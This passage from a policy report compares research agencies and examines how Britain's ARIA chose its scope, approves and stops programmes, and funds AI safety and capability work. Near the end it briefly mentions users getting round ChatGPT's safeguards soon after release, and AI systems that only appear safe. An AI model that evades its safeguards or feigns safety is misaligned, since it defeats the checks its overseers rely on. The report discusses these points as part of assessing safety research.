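A second evaluation followed in August 2026. Hiar (2026) reported in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* that ARPA-E's projects had led to at least 173 new companies, which had raised $15.2bn from private equity investors. Grist put the total further funding at more than $20bn and the number of patents at more than 1,400. About 40% of grants had a "crowding in" effect: once a start-up had shown that a technology could work, other companies tried to copy it.

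These sums are large compared with the $4.2bn that ARPA-E spent, but they do not show what the companies would have raised without it. The evaluation also found that winners gained more patents and funding than rejected applicants. Goldstein and colleagues had found the same, but the winners in their study looked much less remarkable when compared with clean-technology companies in general.

ARPA-E paid for the 2026 evaluation, as Congress had required. The National Academies disclosed that one committee member advised a firm that invested in technologies with ARPA-E funding, and that another managed staff who had ARPA-E grants. The Academies kept both members for their expertise. The funding and these ties are a reason to give more weight to the evaluation's comparisons than to its praise, though they do not discredit it.

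The committee found problems with ARPA-E's hiring, according to *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026). Hiring had shifted towards people late in their careers and people from national laboratories, and a large majority of programme directors had never worked at a start-up. The committee wanted ARPA-E to reward risk-taking and to publish more about projects that missed their milestones. It also advised Congress to raise funding for SCALEUP, which helps earlier grant winners bring their technology to market, from about $40m a year to $120m.

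SCALEUP exists partly because ARPA-E has no customer like the armed forces waiting to buy what it develops. Natron Energy, a battery company with an ARPA-E grant, announced a $1.4bn factory in 2024, failed to find investors as interest in electric vehicles cooled, and closed the following year.

Independence from the rest of the department has not protected ARPA-E from politics either. President Trump tried to withhold its money in his first term. The American Nuclear Society's *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* describes a more recent proposal to cut $150m, or 43%, which implies a current budget of about $350m.

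### ARPA-H and SPRIND

ARPA-H has a far larger budget and a mission almost as broad as medicine. In 2021, Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, drafted a mission to "transform important areas of medicine and health", according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*. His draft excluded anything that ordinary research or business could readily accomplish. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating the Health Advanced Research Projects Agency (HARPA)*, emphasized diseases that companies neglect because treatments would be risky or unprofitable. Both proposals limited the agency to work that others were unlikely to do, but neither confined it to particular diseases.

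Congress placed ARPA-H within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), America's main funder of medical research, but had its director report to the health secretary. This gives the agency some distance from the much larger NIH, but it did not stop the Trump administration from dismissing the first director, Renee Wegrzyn, in February 2025. Medical research is slow, and ARPA-H, created in 2022, has had little time to produce treatments.

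SPRIND's mandate is the closest to ARIA's in breadth. It is a company owned by the German government, and a 2023 law loosened the rules on how it could spend and invest. It often runs "challenges", staged competitions in which several teams work on the same problem and only the most promising advance.

One challenge aims to build new frontier AI laboratories. This is capability research, and it fits the model rather well because an untested approach to AI is at the bottom of its S-curve. A European team may also struggle to raise the money that an American one could, so the funding could support much work that would not otherwise happen. But if the challenge succeeds, it will add competitors at the frontier, which may increase the pressure on everyone to release models quickly. New laboratories might instead develop safer designs, though a funder that wanted this would have to make it a condition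 of the money.

A fixed mission might not have prevented such a programme. IARPA has a much narrower field than SPRIND, but it still spends heavily on machine learning because intelligence agencies want better tools. An agency that wants to favour safety over capability needs a rule about which research to fund, because naming a field is not enough.

### What the copies can show about scope

The agencies differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of scope. HSARPA had less autonomy than ARPA-E, belonged to a younger department and served more clients. ARPA-H has several times ARPA-E's budget, and SPRIND works under another country's laws. The start-up study followed companies for nine years, and two of the four agencies are too young to judge by that standard.

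ARPA-E's record is evidence against the idea that a broad mission must ruin an agency, but it cannot show that ARPA-E would have done worse with a narrower mission. Congress widened ARPA-E's goals in 2020 to include nuclear waste and the resilience of energy infrastructure. The start-up study covers only grants from 2010, so it cannot show whether the change made any difference.

A better test may be possible inside ARPA-E. Alongside its focused programmes, it has run open calls that accept ideas from any area of energy, starting in 2009. Comparing the two kinds of grant would hold the department, the law and much of the management constant. The 25 companies in the start-up study are too few to split by grant type, but ARPA-E now has records on more than 1,700 projects.

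## The 2021 advice to give Britain's new agency a small number of missions

Britain had to decide how broad its agency should be before the agency had any staff or results. The MPs who studied the question wanted a much narrower agency than ARIA became. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then the Science and Technology Committee, published their report, *A new UK research funding agency*, in February 2021. By then the government had promised £800m for the agency but had not said what problem it was supposed to solve.

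### The committee's argument

The committee supported the creation of an agency. Its complaint, as Dunton (2021), in *Cummings's UK ARPA vision is ‘brand in search of a product’*, reported, was that the plan did not yet have a purpose. The argument for narrowing it had three steps:

1. The £800m covered only the agency's first few years, and research of this kind could take 10 to 15 years to pay off. The agency could therefore have no more than two central missions.
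2. DARPA has a clear client, the Department of Defense. Questions about the British agency's remit, organisation and governance would be much easier to answer if it had one too, so it should serve a client, most likely a government department.
3. The government had not explained what the agency was for. Ministers should therefore choose the missions first and appoint a director afterwards.

The committee suggested three possible clients: the health department, for an agency focused on life sciences; the business and energy department, for clean energy; and the Ministry of Defence. Once ministers had chosen, the committee wanted the agency to have a high degree of autonomy, little bureaucracy and freedom from the usual limits on public-sector pay. Computer Weekly quoted the committee's chair, the former business secretary Greg Clark, as warning that the budget would not be put to good use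 if the agency's purpose stayed unfocused.

Most of this reasoning came from witnesses at three hearings in the autumn of 2020. Several wanted a narrow agency, but for different reasons, some much better than others.

### The case for a narrow agency

In the Science and Technology Committee's *A new UK research funding agency* (2020), Mark Walport, who had just stepped down as UKRI's first chief executive, compared DARPA's $3bn a year with the £200m a year on offer in Britain. He listed problems the agency might take on, including artificial general intelligence, a driverless transport system for a big city, a digital model of the whole country and better photosynthesis in plants. He thought any one of these could occupy the entire agency, and that £800m would be enough to tackle one or two of them properly. He said British funders were always under pressure to "salami-slice" their money,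 and tended to pay for five years in the hope that someone else would then take over.

Walport thought UKRI could run such programmes itself, and acknowledged that people would expect him to say so. Jo Johnson, the former minister who had set up UKRI, agreed. Johnson also objected that "high risk, high reward", the government's favourite description of the agency, was not a mission. UKRI already had a fund of about £2bn for national challenges such as driverless cars and zero-carbon flight, and he could not see how the new agency would differ from it.

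William Bonvillian, who had worked on the laws behind several of DARPA's imitators, focused more on how the staff would work together. He told the Science and Technology Committee that about ten programme managers at ARPA-E help decide on one another's proposals, and that no project goes ahead until they have criticised it. They can do this because they all work on energy, whereas managers from unrelated fields would have little useful to say about each other's plans. The British agency's budget was about the size of a small DARPA office's, so he advised the government either to find more money or to concentrate on "one or two technology areas".

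Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Manchester, argued that an agency needs a customer with a problem too hard for today's engineers. GPS, for example, was developed because the American armed forces wanted to know exactly where they were anywhere in the world. Generals who fear for their soldiers' lives are very good at keeping researchers focused, he argued, and people who run hospitals or the electricity grid might do the same. Jones did not think the agency should choose its own remit. Britain's Haldane principle leaves individual funding decisions to researchers, but in his view it had never stopped the government from setting long-term goals.

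Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, agreed, and suggested that Britain might need several agencies, for fields such as health, energy and defence. She worried that a single agency with no link to what the government wanted to buy would be "a castle in the desert". But she warned ministers against managing the research themselves, and said they should set the broad challenge and leave the agency to find the specific problems within it.

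DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, said that having national security as the mission "frames everything", because his staff always know who might use a result and how. He said the work is harder without such a purpose. He had also seen an attempt to build a biomedical version of DARPA in the American health department turn into something very different. He declined to say whether £800m was enough for Britain, so his evidence supports having a mission but not any particular number of missions.

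### The case for a broad agency

The idea of a British agency is usually credited to Dominic Cummings, formerly Boris Johnson's chief adviser, though he said he had only repeated what scientists had been suggesting for decades. He appeared before the Science and Technology Committee in March 2021, a month after it published *A new UK research funding agency* (2021). He proposed a deliberately vague mission: to speed up scientific discovery far beyond the normal pace and to win Britain a strategic advantage in some fields. He did not want Parliament to write in what he called buzzwords, such as "AI, quantum, net zero".

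His main reason was that finding a good problem matters as much as solving it, and sometimes more. When Licklider described a worldwide network of personal computers in the early 1960s, the idea was not on any newspaper's front page, and scientific conferences were not discussing it. A minister choosing missions then would presumably have chosen something more familiar. Cummings therefore wanted the agency's staff to have time to look for people with odd ideas, especially young people who struggled to get funding.

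Cummings also claimed that ARPA became more bureaucratic in 1975 and that this made projects like the internet much harder to fund. The internet is a poor example, because Kahn's networking research did well under Heilmeier, who took over that year. Speech recognition would have been a better one.

Cummings wanted only a director and four trustees to lead the agency. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative member of the committee, asked how they would avoid giving £100m to cranks. Cummings replied that the government had to pick them very carefully, because there was no substitute for funders with good taste in ideas and people. He may be right, but his answer gives Parliament no way to judge their taste until they have spent most of the money.

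Ottoline Leyser, Walport's successor at UKRI, defended breadth on different grounds. She told the Science and Technology Committee that the agency's main purpose should be to test new ways of funding research, so that UKRI could copy the ones that worked. An agency that did only this would be useful whatever subject it funded, so she thought the size of its budget mattered less too. UKRI itself needed extra government approval for any "novel and contentious" spending, which slowed it down. She kept to this view when MPs began examining the Bill in April 2021. According to Parallel Parliament (2021), a website that republishes parliamentary debates, she said the agency was there to add something new, not to fix a problem.

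Leyser's argument has a weakness that nobody raised at the hearing. An experiment with funding methods needs comparisons, and an agency with a dozen programmes in a dozen fields cannot easily tell whether a programme succeeded because of how it was funded or because the science was ready. A funder would learn more about methods by trying several in one field. Leyser herself saw a "huge advantage" in having a focus, as long as the agency's first hires could help choose it.

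The hearings also produced some evidence against relying on a client. Bonvillian said the US Air Force did not want stealth aircraft because they handled badly and would crash if their computers failed. DARPA got the technology adopted by bypassing the air force and going to the defense secretary. Regina Dugan, a former DARPA director who was then running the health research funder Wellcome Leap, said an agency must be close enough to its users to understand their problems, but not so close that it cannot challenge their beliefs. She wanted Britain to focus, and thought health was a natural choice because the National Health Service could use the results. But when an MP asked whether the agency needed a single customer, she answered that "first adopters can take many forms".

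### The government's reply and the 2022 Act

Amanda Solloway, the science minister, had not told the committee which problems the agency would work on. When Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked her in November 2020 what problem it would solve, she replied: "I will hand that over to the scientists." Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party asked whether it would work on quantum technology, driverless vehicles or the ageing population, and Solloway said it could be any of them.

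The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's formal reply in April 2021. Research Professional News reported that Solloway defended an "open mission" for the agency but conceded that each programme needed a clear research focus. This was a substantial concession, because she accepted that money should go to defined goals and disputed only who should define them, and at what level. Clark was apparently not satisfied. UK Parliament's *A new UK research funding agency* lists a letter he sent Solloway in May about the reply, and her answer 16 days later.

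The government had published its Bill in March, before answering the committee. James Tooze of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for British research, called the Bill "relatively threadbare" because it left the agency's direction to a chair and chief executive who had not yet been appointed. Stringer pointed out that the Bill had no overall mission statement. It mentioned only the economy, innovation and the quality of life, which are broad enough to cover almost any research.

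Parliament kept the substance of this wording when it passed the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act in 2022. The Act allows ARIA to give particular weight to the large benefits that research might bring, even if the research is very likely to fail. This protects a programme director who backs a project that will probably fail, but it does not help the director choose among such projects.

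Stringer had feared that the Bill would let ministers take control of the agency whenever they liked, and Cummings agreed that it contained too many restrictions. Under the final Act, ministers can give ARIA directions on grounds of national security, but they have no general power to choose its research. They still have considerable influence because they appoint the chair and set the agency's budget. They cannot dissolve ARIA in its first ten years, which partly meets the committee's request for patience, but the Act does not guarantee its budget for that long.

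ARIA is also exempt from the usual rules on public procurement and freedom of information. An MP asked Highnam whether DARPA had the "extreme freedom" that Cummings wanted for ARIA. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange, he replied that DARPA works within a number of laws and regulations, with some special authorities that let it move faster. ARIA therefore has a looser mandate than DARPA and, in these respects, looser rules.

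### AI in the debate

AI came up often in the autumn hearings, but as something to build or use. Leyser described it as a technology that could raise productivity across the economy. Mazzucato recalled that "AI and the data economy" had been one of the four grand challenges in Clark's own industrial strategy. Walport included AGI in his list of problems for the agency, but he discussed how to develop it, as a step towards understanding human thought, and not how to make it safe. He added that £800m would not look like a huge investment in AI by world standards, which suggested that the agency would struggle to compete with the leading companies.

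Cummings opposed naming any field in the law, including AI, so his objection would also have applied to AI safety. He left open the possibility that the agency would choose the subject for itself.

In October 2023, when ARIA was already at work, Jonathan Dupont of Public First, a policy and polling company, made a proposal that did concern safety. In *AI Safety Paper*, Dupont (2023) thought AI systems much more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous by default, because nobody knew how to give them goals reliably or how to tell a safe system from one that merely appeared safe. He recommended that the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government body studying advanced AI, work with ARIA to list the unsolved technical problems and that prizes then go to researchers who made substantial progress on them.

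Dupont proposed a modest role for ARIA and gave most of the work to the taskforce, including new tests for dangerous abilities and quarterly reports on the companies' safety plans. He also advised the taskforce not to build a large model of its own, partly because it could not afford to compete and partly because building one might encourage a race. He did not suggest a budget or ask for AI safety to become ARIA's mission.

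### Does a small budget mean few missions?

Walport's argument depends on what counts as a mission. A digital model of Britain is a single project that might well use up £800m, but health and clean energy, which the committee suggested, are whole fields. Mazzucato told the committee that the American government spends $40bn a year on health innovation. If a small agency had to cover its field systematically, as Walport wanted, £800m would not pay for even one mission on that scale. But an agency that only had to find a few promising gaps could look in several fields.

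The witnesses' own figures also suggest that the agency could afford more than one or two projects:

| Funder | Size | Average for each project | What Britain's budget would buy at that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $3bn a year, over 250 programmes | About $12m a year | About 17 programmes |
| UKRI's challenge fund | About £2bn in total, about 25 challenges | £80m in total | 10 challenges |

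The first row uses Bonvillian's conversion of the British budget to $200m a year. The second compares the whole £800m with the challenge fund, using Johnson's estimate of the fund's size and a count of its challenges by John Kingman, UKRI's chair. These are rough averages, and some projects were no doubt much larger than others. But UKRI started the challenge fund while Walport was in charge, and he praised it for sharing features with DARPA. If £2bn could support 25 challenges at UKRI, it is hard to see why £800m could support only two at the new agency.

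Bonvillian's argument is stronger because it concerns staff rather than money. ARPA-E had about 12 programme managers on a budget of $400m, so an agency half that size might have six. Each would have five colleagues able to spot a bad idea if they all worked in the same field, and none if they worked in six different fields. Outside reviewers could catch some of the bad ideas, but they do not share responsibility for the agency's results, and at ARIA the director can overrule them.

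A small budget therefore limits the number of programmes, and a small staff makes it risky to scatter them across many fields. Parliament does not have to fix the subject in advance for either reason. An agency could follow Bonvillian's advice by choosing two or three related fields itself and hiring several directors in each.

### Would AI safety have qualified?

If ministers had followed the committee's advice in 2021, they would probably have chosen health, clean energy or defence. AI safety had no obvious sponsor then. The Ministry of Defence might have paid for research into dependable military software, but it had less reason to care whether a commercial chatbot could help an amateur make a weapon. An agency with a health mission would have had to interpret its remit very broadly to fund something like Safeguarded AI. This supports Cummings's claim that the most important problems may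 not be on anyone's list when the list is drawn up.

However, an agency that can choose to fund AI safety can also neglect it. If AI safety had been one of two missions, it might have received about £400m of the original £800m, nearly seven times the budget of Safeguarded AI. Covering many subjects instead gave AI safety a chance of some money but no claim to a large share.

The lack of a client is the harder problem. In Jones's examples, the client both defines the problem and uses the solution. The armed forces asked for GPS and then put it in their equipment. In AI safety, these roles fall to different organisations. A government body such as the AI Security Institute can say which tests or safeguards it needs, but the companies that build frontier models would have to adopt most of the results. As Casper and colleagues observed, those companies have often lacked strong enough reasons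 to use the safety methods they already have.

Walport doubted in 2020 that ARPA-E would do well, because it was not clear who its customer was. It has since done better than he feared, and much better than HSARPA, which had plenty of clients. ARPA-E's founders assumed that venture capitalists would fund its inventions, and when investors left clean energy, the agency had to hire people with business experience and assign them to each project to plan a route to market. Bonvillian thought Britain should study this closely. A programme on AI safety would need people in a similar role from the start, to find out what would persuade a developer, an insurer or a regulator to use the results, and to tell the researchers early if nothing would.

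The committee insisted that missions be chosen before a director, which would have made it harder to respond to a field that changed as quickly as AI did between 2021 and 2023. The Wellcome Trust took a middle course with Wellcome Leap, choosing human health as the focus, then recruiting a chief executive and letting her shape the strategy. Leyser's proposal was looser still, since the agency's first recruits would have helped to pick the focus. Either approach could have given ARIA a few missions by 2023, with AI safety as a plausible candidate, but ministers would have had to accept a choice made largely by others.

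## How ARIA selects and stops research without a fixed mission

Ministers rejected the 2021 advice to give the agency one or two missions. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*, they said they would not set specific criteria for ARIA's funding decisions or its programme managers' goals. Any focus therefore has to come from ARIA itself.

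Gur and Clifford confirmed at a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing in September 2025 that the government intervenes little in ARIA's work (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The Treasury approved a single business case for the whole agency. When ARIA draws down money, its finance staff talk to the department's finance staff without discussing individual programmes.

### Directors and opportunity spaces

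ARIA selects research first through its choice of programme directors. Gur looked for technical depth and for independent thinkers who would drop an idea if they found a better one. Many of the second group of directors arrived with a programme in mind, and ARIA told them to find at least one alternative before pursuing it. Jenny Read, a vision scientist from Newcastle, joined ARIA to work on robot vision but decided, after talking to researchers, that robots' bodies needed more attention.

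Gur defended the broad mandate partly as a way to attract such people. He gave the example of Nathan Wolfe, a virologist who had moved from Stanford because he thought that engineering how cells use energy could become as important as genetic engineering. Wolfe could not think of another agency that would let him pursue this. ARIA's annual report, published ten months later, names a different director, Ryan Olf, for the programme. Gur's argument is plausible, but breadth is not the only way to recruit strong managers, since IARPA has attracted them to a fixed field.

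Each director then worked within an opportunity space. ARIA (2023) set three tests for one:

1. It must be "important if true", meaning that it could give society a significant new capability.
2. It must be under-explored relative to its potential impact.
3. It must be ripe for new people, ideas or money to make a difference.

ARIA argued that better robot bodies were needed because ageing populations would leave too few people to do physical work. It added that robots' brains were improving faster than their bodies, and that new materials and manufacturing methods had made better bodies possible.

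The second and third tests resemble the conditions that Azoulay and colleagues set for the DARPA model, and they should keep ARIA away from crowded fields. But they don't limit the number of subjects, since plant biology, brain implants and ocean sensors can all pass. They also leave out one of Heilmeier's most useful questions, how to measure success.

Until 2026, each new director spent their first months defining an opportunity space, so the number of spaces grew as ARIA hired. Gur had named too much breadth as a risk, but still expected 12 to 20 spaces in the first decade. He hoped his successor would learn to close some areas and double the funding of others.

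That successor was Kathleen Fisher, who had run one of DARPA's technical offices and took over in February 2026. Six months later, she replaced the 14 opportunity spaces with seven, which are described in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*. She had noticed that directors in separate spaces kept turning to the same technologies and engineering problems. ARIA now sets the spaces in advance, and the next group of directors, who start in May 2027, will design programmes within them.

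This is the closest ARIA has come to following the 2021 advice, although it made the choice itself and had three years of experience by then. The new spaces are still very wide. Programmable Physiology, for example, ranges from networks of molecules to the whole human body.

The change also left AI safety without a space of its own. Safeguarded AI began in a space called Mathematics for Safe AI and now belongs to Trust Everything, Everywhere, which covers how people and machines can deal with one another securely. A future director could still propose a safety programme, but would probably have to present it as research on trust.

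### Getting a programme approved

The public thesis narrows the work further, because the director judges applicants by how well they fit it. ARIA's leadership approves each programme after hearing from a panel of outside experts.

As a further test, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that ARIA should run a programme only if its success alone would justify the agency's existence. Clifford is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists think this way. Gur made a similar case for a varied portfolio, noting that DARPA had funded the mRNA technology behind some Covid vaccines about a decade before the pandemic made it valuable. The example supports breadth but is hard to reconcile with ending programmes after three to five years.

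Clifford's test requires ambition, but a director can pass it by describing a large enough potential benefit. The test also assesses each programme separately, so 15 unrelated programmes could all pass, and ARIA can't use it to judge when it has taken on too many subjects.

The approval stage also seems not to have been very strict. Clifford had worried that the first eight directors might produce only four programmes, and he was pleased that they produced eight. Gur said that several directors had changed their plans a great deal along the way, so the process did improve programmes, but it seems to have stopped none of them from launching one. Gur expected to turn down at least one of the next six or seven.

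In the year to March 2026, ARIA approved eight new programmes and opened them to applicants. Its target was seven. A target for the number of launches gives managers a reason to approve a doubtful thesis. ARIA appears to have recognised this danger, because it added "programme selection and challenge" to its main strategic risks that year. In response, it hired a chief technology officer to strengthen technical scrutiny and revised its minimum standards for approval.

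### Time limits

Directors usually serve three years and can extend their terms by two, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design*. ARIA argues that the deadline forces them to cut failing projects and put more money into promising ones.

The deadline also rules out much research. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that only a small part of the research Britain should fund suits ARIA, because someone has to be able to pursue the idea in a short time, and that ARIA does not try to do basic research. ARIA therefore restricts what it funds by how long the work takes rather than by subject.

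Allison Gardner objected that three years is too short for some experiments, and Gur replied that a second or third programme could follow the first. Clifford did not want researchers to become dependent on ARIA, because they tend to ask whoever funds an idea first for more funding.

Gardner's worry is justified for some kinds of research. A robotics company with a working prototype can look for investors, but a mathematician whose proofs about AI systems have no commercial use yet may find nobody to take over the funding from ARIA.

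Short terms also mean directors soon need new jobs. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative member of the committee, asked what would stop a director from joining an organisation they had just given £10m. Gur said directors could not fund projects they had a financial interest in, and would have to withdraw from decisions about a possible employer. But ARIA was still writing its policy for people who leave, and its first directors had by then committed about £450m.

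### Stopping projects

ARIA finds projects to stop mainly through its quarterly reviews. Gur said that ARIA celebrated red ratings because they showed that staff were learning. This attitude is healthy because a director who has spent months choosing a project will not want to admit that it was a mistake.

ARIA can easily act on a bad rating because its research agreements let it stop future payments with 60 days' notice. In March 2026, about £370m of the £514m in active agreements was still to be spent. In principle, ARIA could redirect most of that money within months.

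It is much less clear how often ARIA stops projects. Gur mentioned two closures, both in Suraj Bramhavar's programme on AI hardware, and ARIA gives no total in its 2025–26 annual report. Two closures among more than 200 funded teams would be about 1%, compared with the 5% of projects that ARPA-E had ended by 2014. The true figure may be higher, because ARIA may have closed others since the hearing. Many of its projects are also too new to have failed.

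ARIA made larger changes to whole programmes that year. It redirected parts of Safeguarded AI and doubled its investment in AI hardware. It also paused Collective Flourishing, which was to develop tools to help communities think through complex problems, because the programme's director had gone on extended leave, not because of poor results. Giving one person so much control lets ARIA move quickly, but it leaves a programme vulnerable when that person is away.

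Clifford told MPs in 2025 that ARIA was not yet moving money between programmes based on their performance. A year later, ARIA listed "portfolio management too passive" as another new strategic risk and introduced annual reviews of every programme. The annual reviews could matter more than the quarterly ones, because a director is well placed to spot a weak project but unlikely to recommend ending the whole programme.

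ARIA should also publish how many projects it closes each year and why. Gardner pointed out that failures usually contain something valuable, and other researchers can learn from them only if they hear about them. MPs could also use the figures to judge whether ARIA is as willing to stop work as it says.

### Ethics committees and climate cooling

ARIA's most public dispute so far has been over Exploring Climate Cooling, a programme on ways to cool the planet deliberately. Gardner asked at the hearing whether an ethics committee could stop such work. She believed ARIA had already closed one of the projects after a public backlash, but according to a correction to the transcript, no project had closed and the programme was still running.

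ARIA set up an oversight committee of international experts for the programme. Its members could see all the information about the projects, and they reviewed the proposals and advised Gur before he approved any. They could also publish their concerns at any time without asking permission. A separate committee of ARIA's board considers ethics across the agency. Both committees are advisory, and Gur said they had no power to stop research.

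Gur argued that a committee with a veto would approve only what its most cautious members could accept, which would defeat the purpose of an agency meant to take risks. He preferred openness. The director had changed the programme after early criticism and set rules about what applicants could do. ARIA then published the proposals, the contracts and answers to the public's questions. Gardner said she understood Gur's argument, but noted that many people in AI ethics want a formal point at which someone decides whether work may go ahead.

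The right to speak publicly is a real check because ARIA depends on public trust, but ARIA pays at least some of the people meant to criticise it. ARIA (2026) lists a direct award of £30,000 over five years to a member of the climate committee. The sum is modest, and unpaid experts might give the job less time, but the arrangement is not fully independent. The board's ethics committee also met only twice in 2025–26, although ARIA's risk rules call for reviews three times a year.

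Publicity also works slowly, which matters most when a project could do irreversible harm. ARIA could give a committee the power to block a short list of acts, such as releasing material into the atmosphere or publishing an AI model with dangerous abilities. Directors would still choose the science. This would answer most of Gur's objection, since a committee with such limited powers could not turn every unusual proposal into a cautious one.

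Clifford saw the dispute as a test of ARIA's independence and thanked the science secretary for defending it. ARIA passed that test, but nobody yet knows whether the oversight committee would catch a dangerous project in time.

### How widely the money is spread

ARIA's accounts show how much it spent on research in each of its 14 opportunity spaces before Fisher merged them.

| Opportunity space | Spending, 2025–26 |
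|---|---|
| Nature Computes Better (AI hardware) | £23.1m |
| Scoping Our Planet | £17.5m |
| Smarter Robot Bodies | £16.9m |
| Scalable Neural Interfaces | £15.1m |
| Mathematics for Safe AI | £14.6m |
| Programmable Plants | £12.5m |
| Future Proofing Our Climate and Weather | £8.7m |
| Seven newer spaces combined | £0.8m |
| Total | £109.3m |

ARIA spent another £17.7m on "activation partners", outside organisations that help researchers start companies, build prototypes and find collaborators. That was more than it spent on mathematics for safe AI.

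The average for the 14 spaces, £7.8m, is misleading because half of them had barely started. A better guide is the £184m that Parliament allowed ARIA to spend that year, which comes to about £13m per space if shared equally, before deducting running costs. A typical ARIA programme costs about £50m over three to five years, or £10m to £17m a year. The budget could therefore support roughly one programme per space, and ARIA had 15 programmes. If ARIA had reached Gur's upper figure of 20 spaces on the same budget, the average would have fallen to £9m, which is less than most programmes need.

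Each space contained only one programme, so the spaces did little to concentrate ARIA's work and mostly described the wider field around each director's programme. Bonvillian warned about this problem in 2020, when he said that managers can criticise one another's plans properly only if they work in related fields. Clifford told MPs that the directors supported one another, and Gur said that, for any project, somebody around the table would know why ARIA had funded it. That helps with accountability, but it does not ensure that a colleague knows the field well enough to say that the project is a mistake.

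Merging its spaces into seven should help ARIA focus. Its annual budget of £220m would give each space about £31m, enough for two or three programmes, and the planned rise to £400m would allow four or five. However, Fisher said that every existing programme would continue unchanged, so the merger has not yet concentrated any money. It will do so only if ARIA hires several directors to work on related problems within a space, rather than on unrelated parts of a broad space such as Programmable Physiology.

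### Funding AI capability as well as safety

The three tests do not cover whether one programme's success would make another's goal harder to achieve. This omission matters most in AI, where ARIA is funding both capability and safety research.

Scaling Compute, Bramhavar's programme, aims to make AI hardware much cheaper. ARIA (2024) raised the possibility of cutting the cost and energy use of AI chips by a factor of 1,000. The programme began with individual components, but ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) explains that a chip that is impressive on its own may bring little benefit once it is connected to memory, networks, power and cooling. The £50m Scaling Inference Lab will therefore let start-ups test their hardware in complete systems. ARIA said the Lab doubled its investment in the programme, which implies a total of around £100m, compared with £59m for Safeguarded AI.

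AI Scientist is far smaller, with spending of £1.5m by March 2026. It funds 12 nine-month projects to test whether AI systems can form hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories and decide what to try next. Subjects include cancer vaccines, new materials and battery lifespan. ARIA wants to learn where these systems fail and whether they can recover when an experiment goes wrong.

Scaling Trust, which has a budget of nearly £50m, is meant to let AI agents negotiate and work together securely on people's behalf. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, one team is putting hidden markers into robots' movements, and another is studying models that produce a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA will test the resulting tools in a competition where other participants try to defeat them.

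Scaling Trust has a good deal in common with safety research, because a model that can prove its answers would be useful to anyone worried about deception or error. But companies will also give more work to agents they can trust, which is one of the sceptics' objections to this kind of research. ARIA is open about wanting this in some cases. In *Opportunity seeds*, which describes grants of up to £500,000 for ideas outside the main programmes, ARIA hopes that cheap ways to verify physical objects will "advance physical AI capabilities".

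AI Scientist is probably too small to conflict with ARIA's safety work, and a careful record of its failures could be useful to safety researchers. Scaling Compute is harder to reconcile with that work. Cheaper hardware would help universities that cannot afford large experiments, including experiments on safety, and it could reduce AI's energy use. But it would also help everyone else who builds AI, and companies may well spend the savings on larger models. ARIA now spends more on making AI cheaper than on Safeguarded AI, a safety programme whose direction it changed because frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected.

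Under Clifford's test, ARIA should judge a programme by what would happen if it succeeded. A thousandfold fall in the cost of AI chips would greatly increase the number of people who could build and run powerful systems. If ARIA counts the benefits of success when it approves the programme, it should also count the risks of success. This applies even though ARIA's £100m will probably have little effect on the pace of development, since companies spend so much on AI chips and most risky programmes fail.

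ARIA could keep Scaling Compute, which may bring large benefits well beyond AI companies, but require every thesis on AI to explain how success would affect the risks that ARIA's safety programmes are trying to reduce. It could ask the outside reviewers to check the explanation. It could also reserve time on the Lab's equipment for safety researchers. None of these steps would need a fixed mission or a change in the law.

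## Safeguarded AI as first designed

Within its very broad remit, ARIA funded one narrow programme on AI safety. Safeguarded AI, launched in 2024, aimed to let people use highly capable AI in settings such as power grids, with a mathematical proof that the risk of harm stayed below an agreed limit. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", designed and directed the programme. Yoshua Bengio, who had won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for his work on deep learning, joined as scientific director that August. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), his own research had the similar aim of finding efficient ways to assure people that an AI system would not take harmful actions.

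### Why ARIA expected nobody else to pay

Developers usually check a new model with evaluations, which put a fixed set of questions to the model and count the unsafe answers, and with red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. In ARIA's 2024 programme thesis, Dalrymple accepted that both methods help but argued that neither offers much reassurance when it finds nothing wrong. Users will try prompts that the testers never thought of, and will build the model into larger programs that nobody tested. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

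Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that held for every plausible starting condition, including those nobody had tried. He found that very little research had been done on this, even by AI safety standards, because most people considered it "impossible or impracticable". They thought it would either fail or take so long and deliver so little that everyone would use ordinary frontier models instead.

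This is a reasonable case for an advanced research agency to fund the work. But the fact that funders neglect an idea is weak evidence that it is promising, because they also neglect hopeless ideas. Dalrymple also expected that full use of the method in a single field could be worth billions of pounds. If he was right, companies might well have paid for the later stages, though they were unlikely to pay for the underlying mathematics, which ARIA planned to give away.

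ARIA also had to explain how its work differed from that of the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* distinguishes the two by timescale. The institute's research fed directly into policy, while ARIA would back fundamental research that might open up new approaches in 3 to 10 years.

More broadly, Dalrymple hoped to change the incentives of countries and companies racing to build powerful AI. In a simplified model, he assumed that people in 2024 expected the safe route to need 30 years of research and to earn only about 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI in the meantime, so nobody would agree to take it. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, each player would have reason to cooperate as long as the others did. These were rough assumptions, and a demonstration on a power grid could do little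 to test them.

### How the gatekeeper works

Dalrymple and Skalse wrote their paper with 15 others, including Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems with these parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
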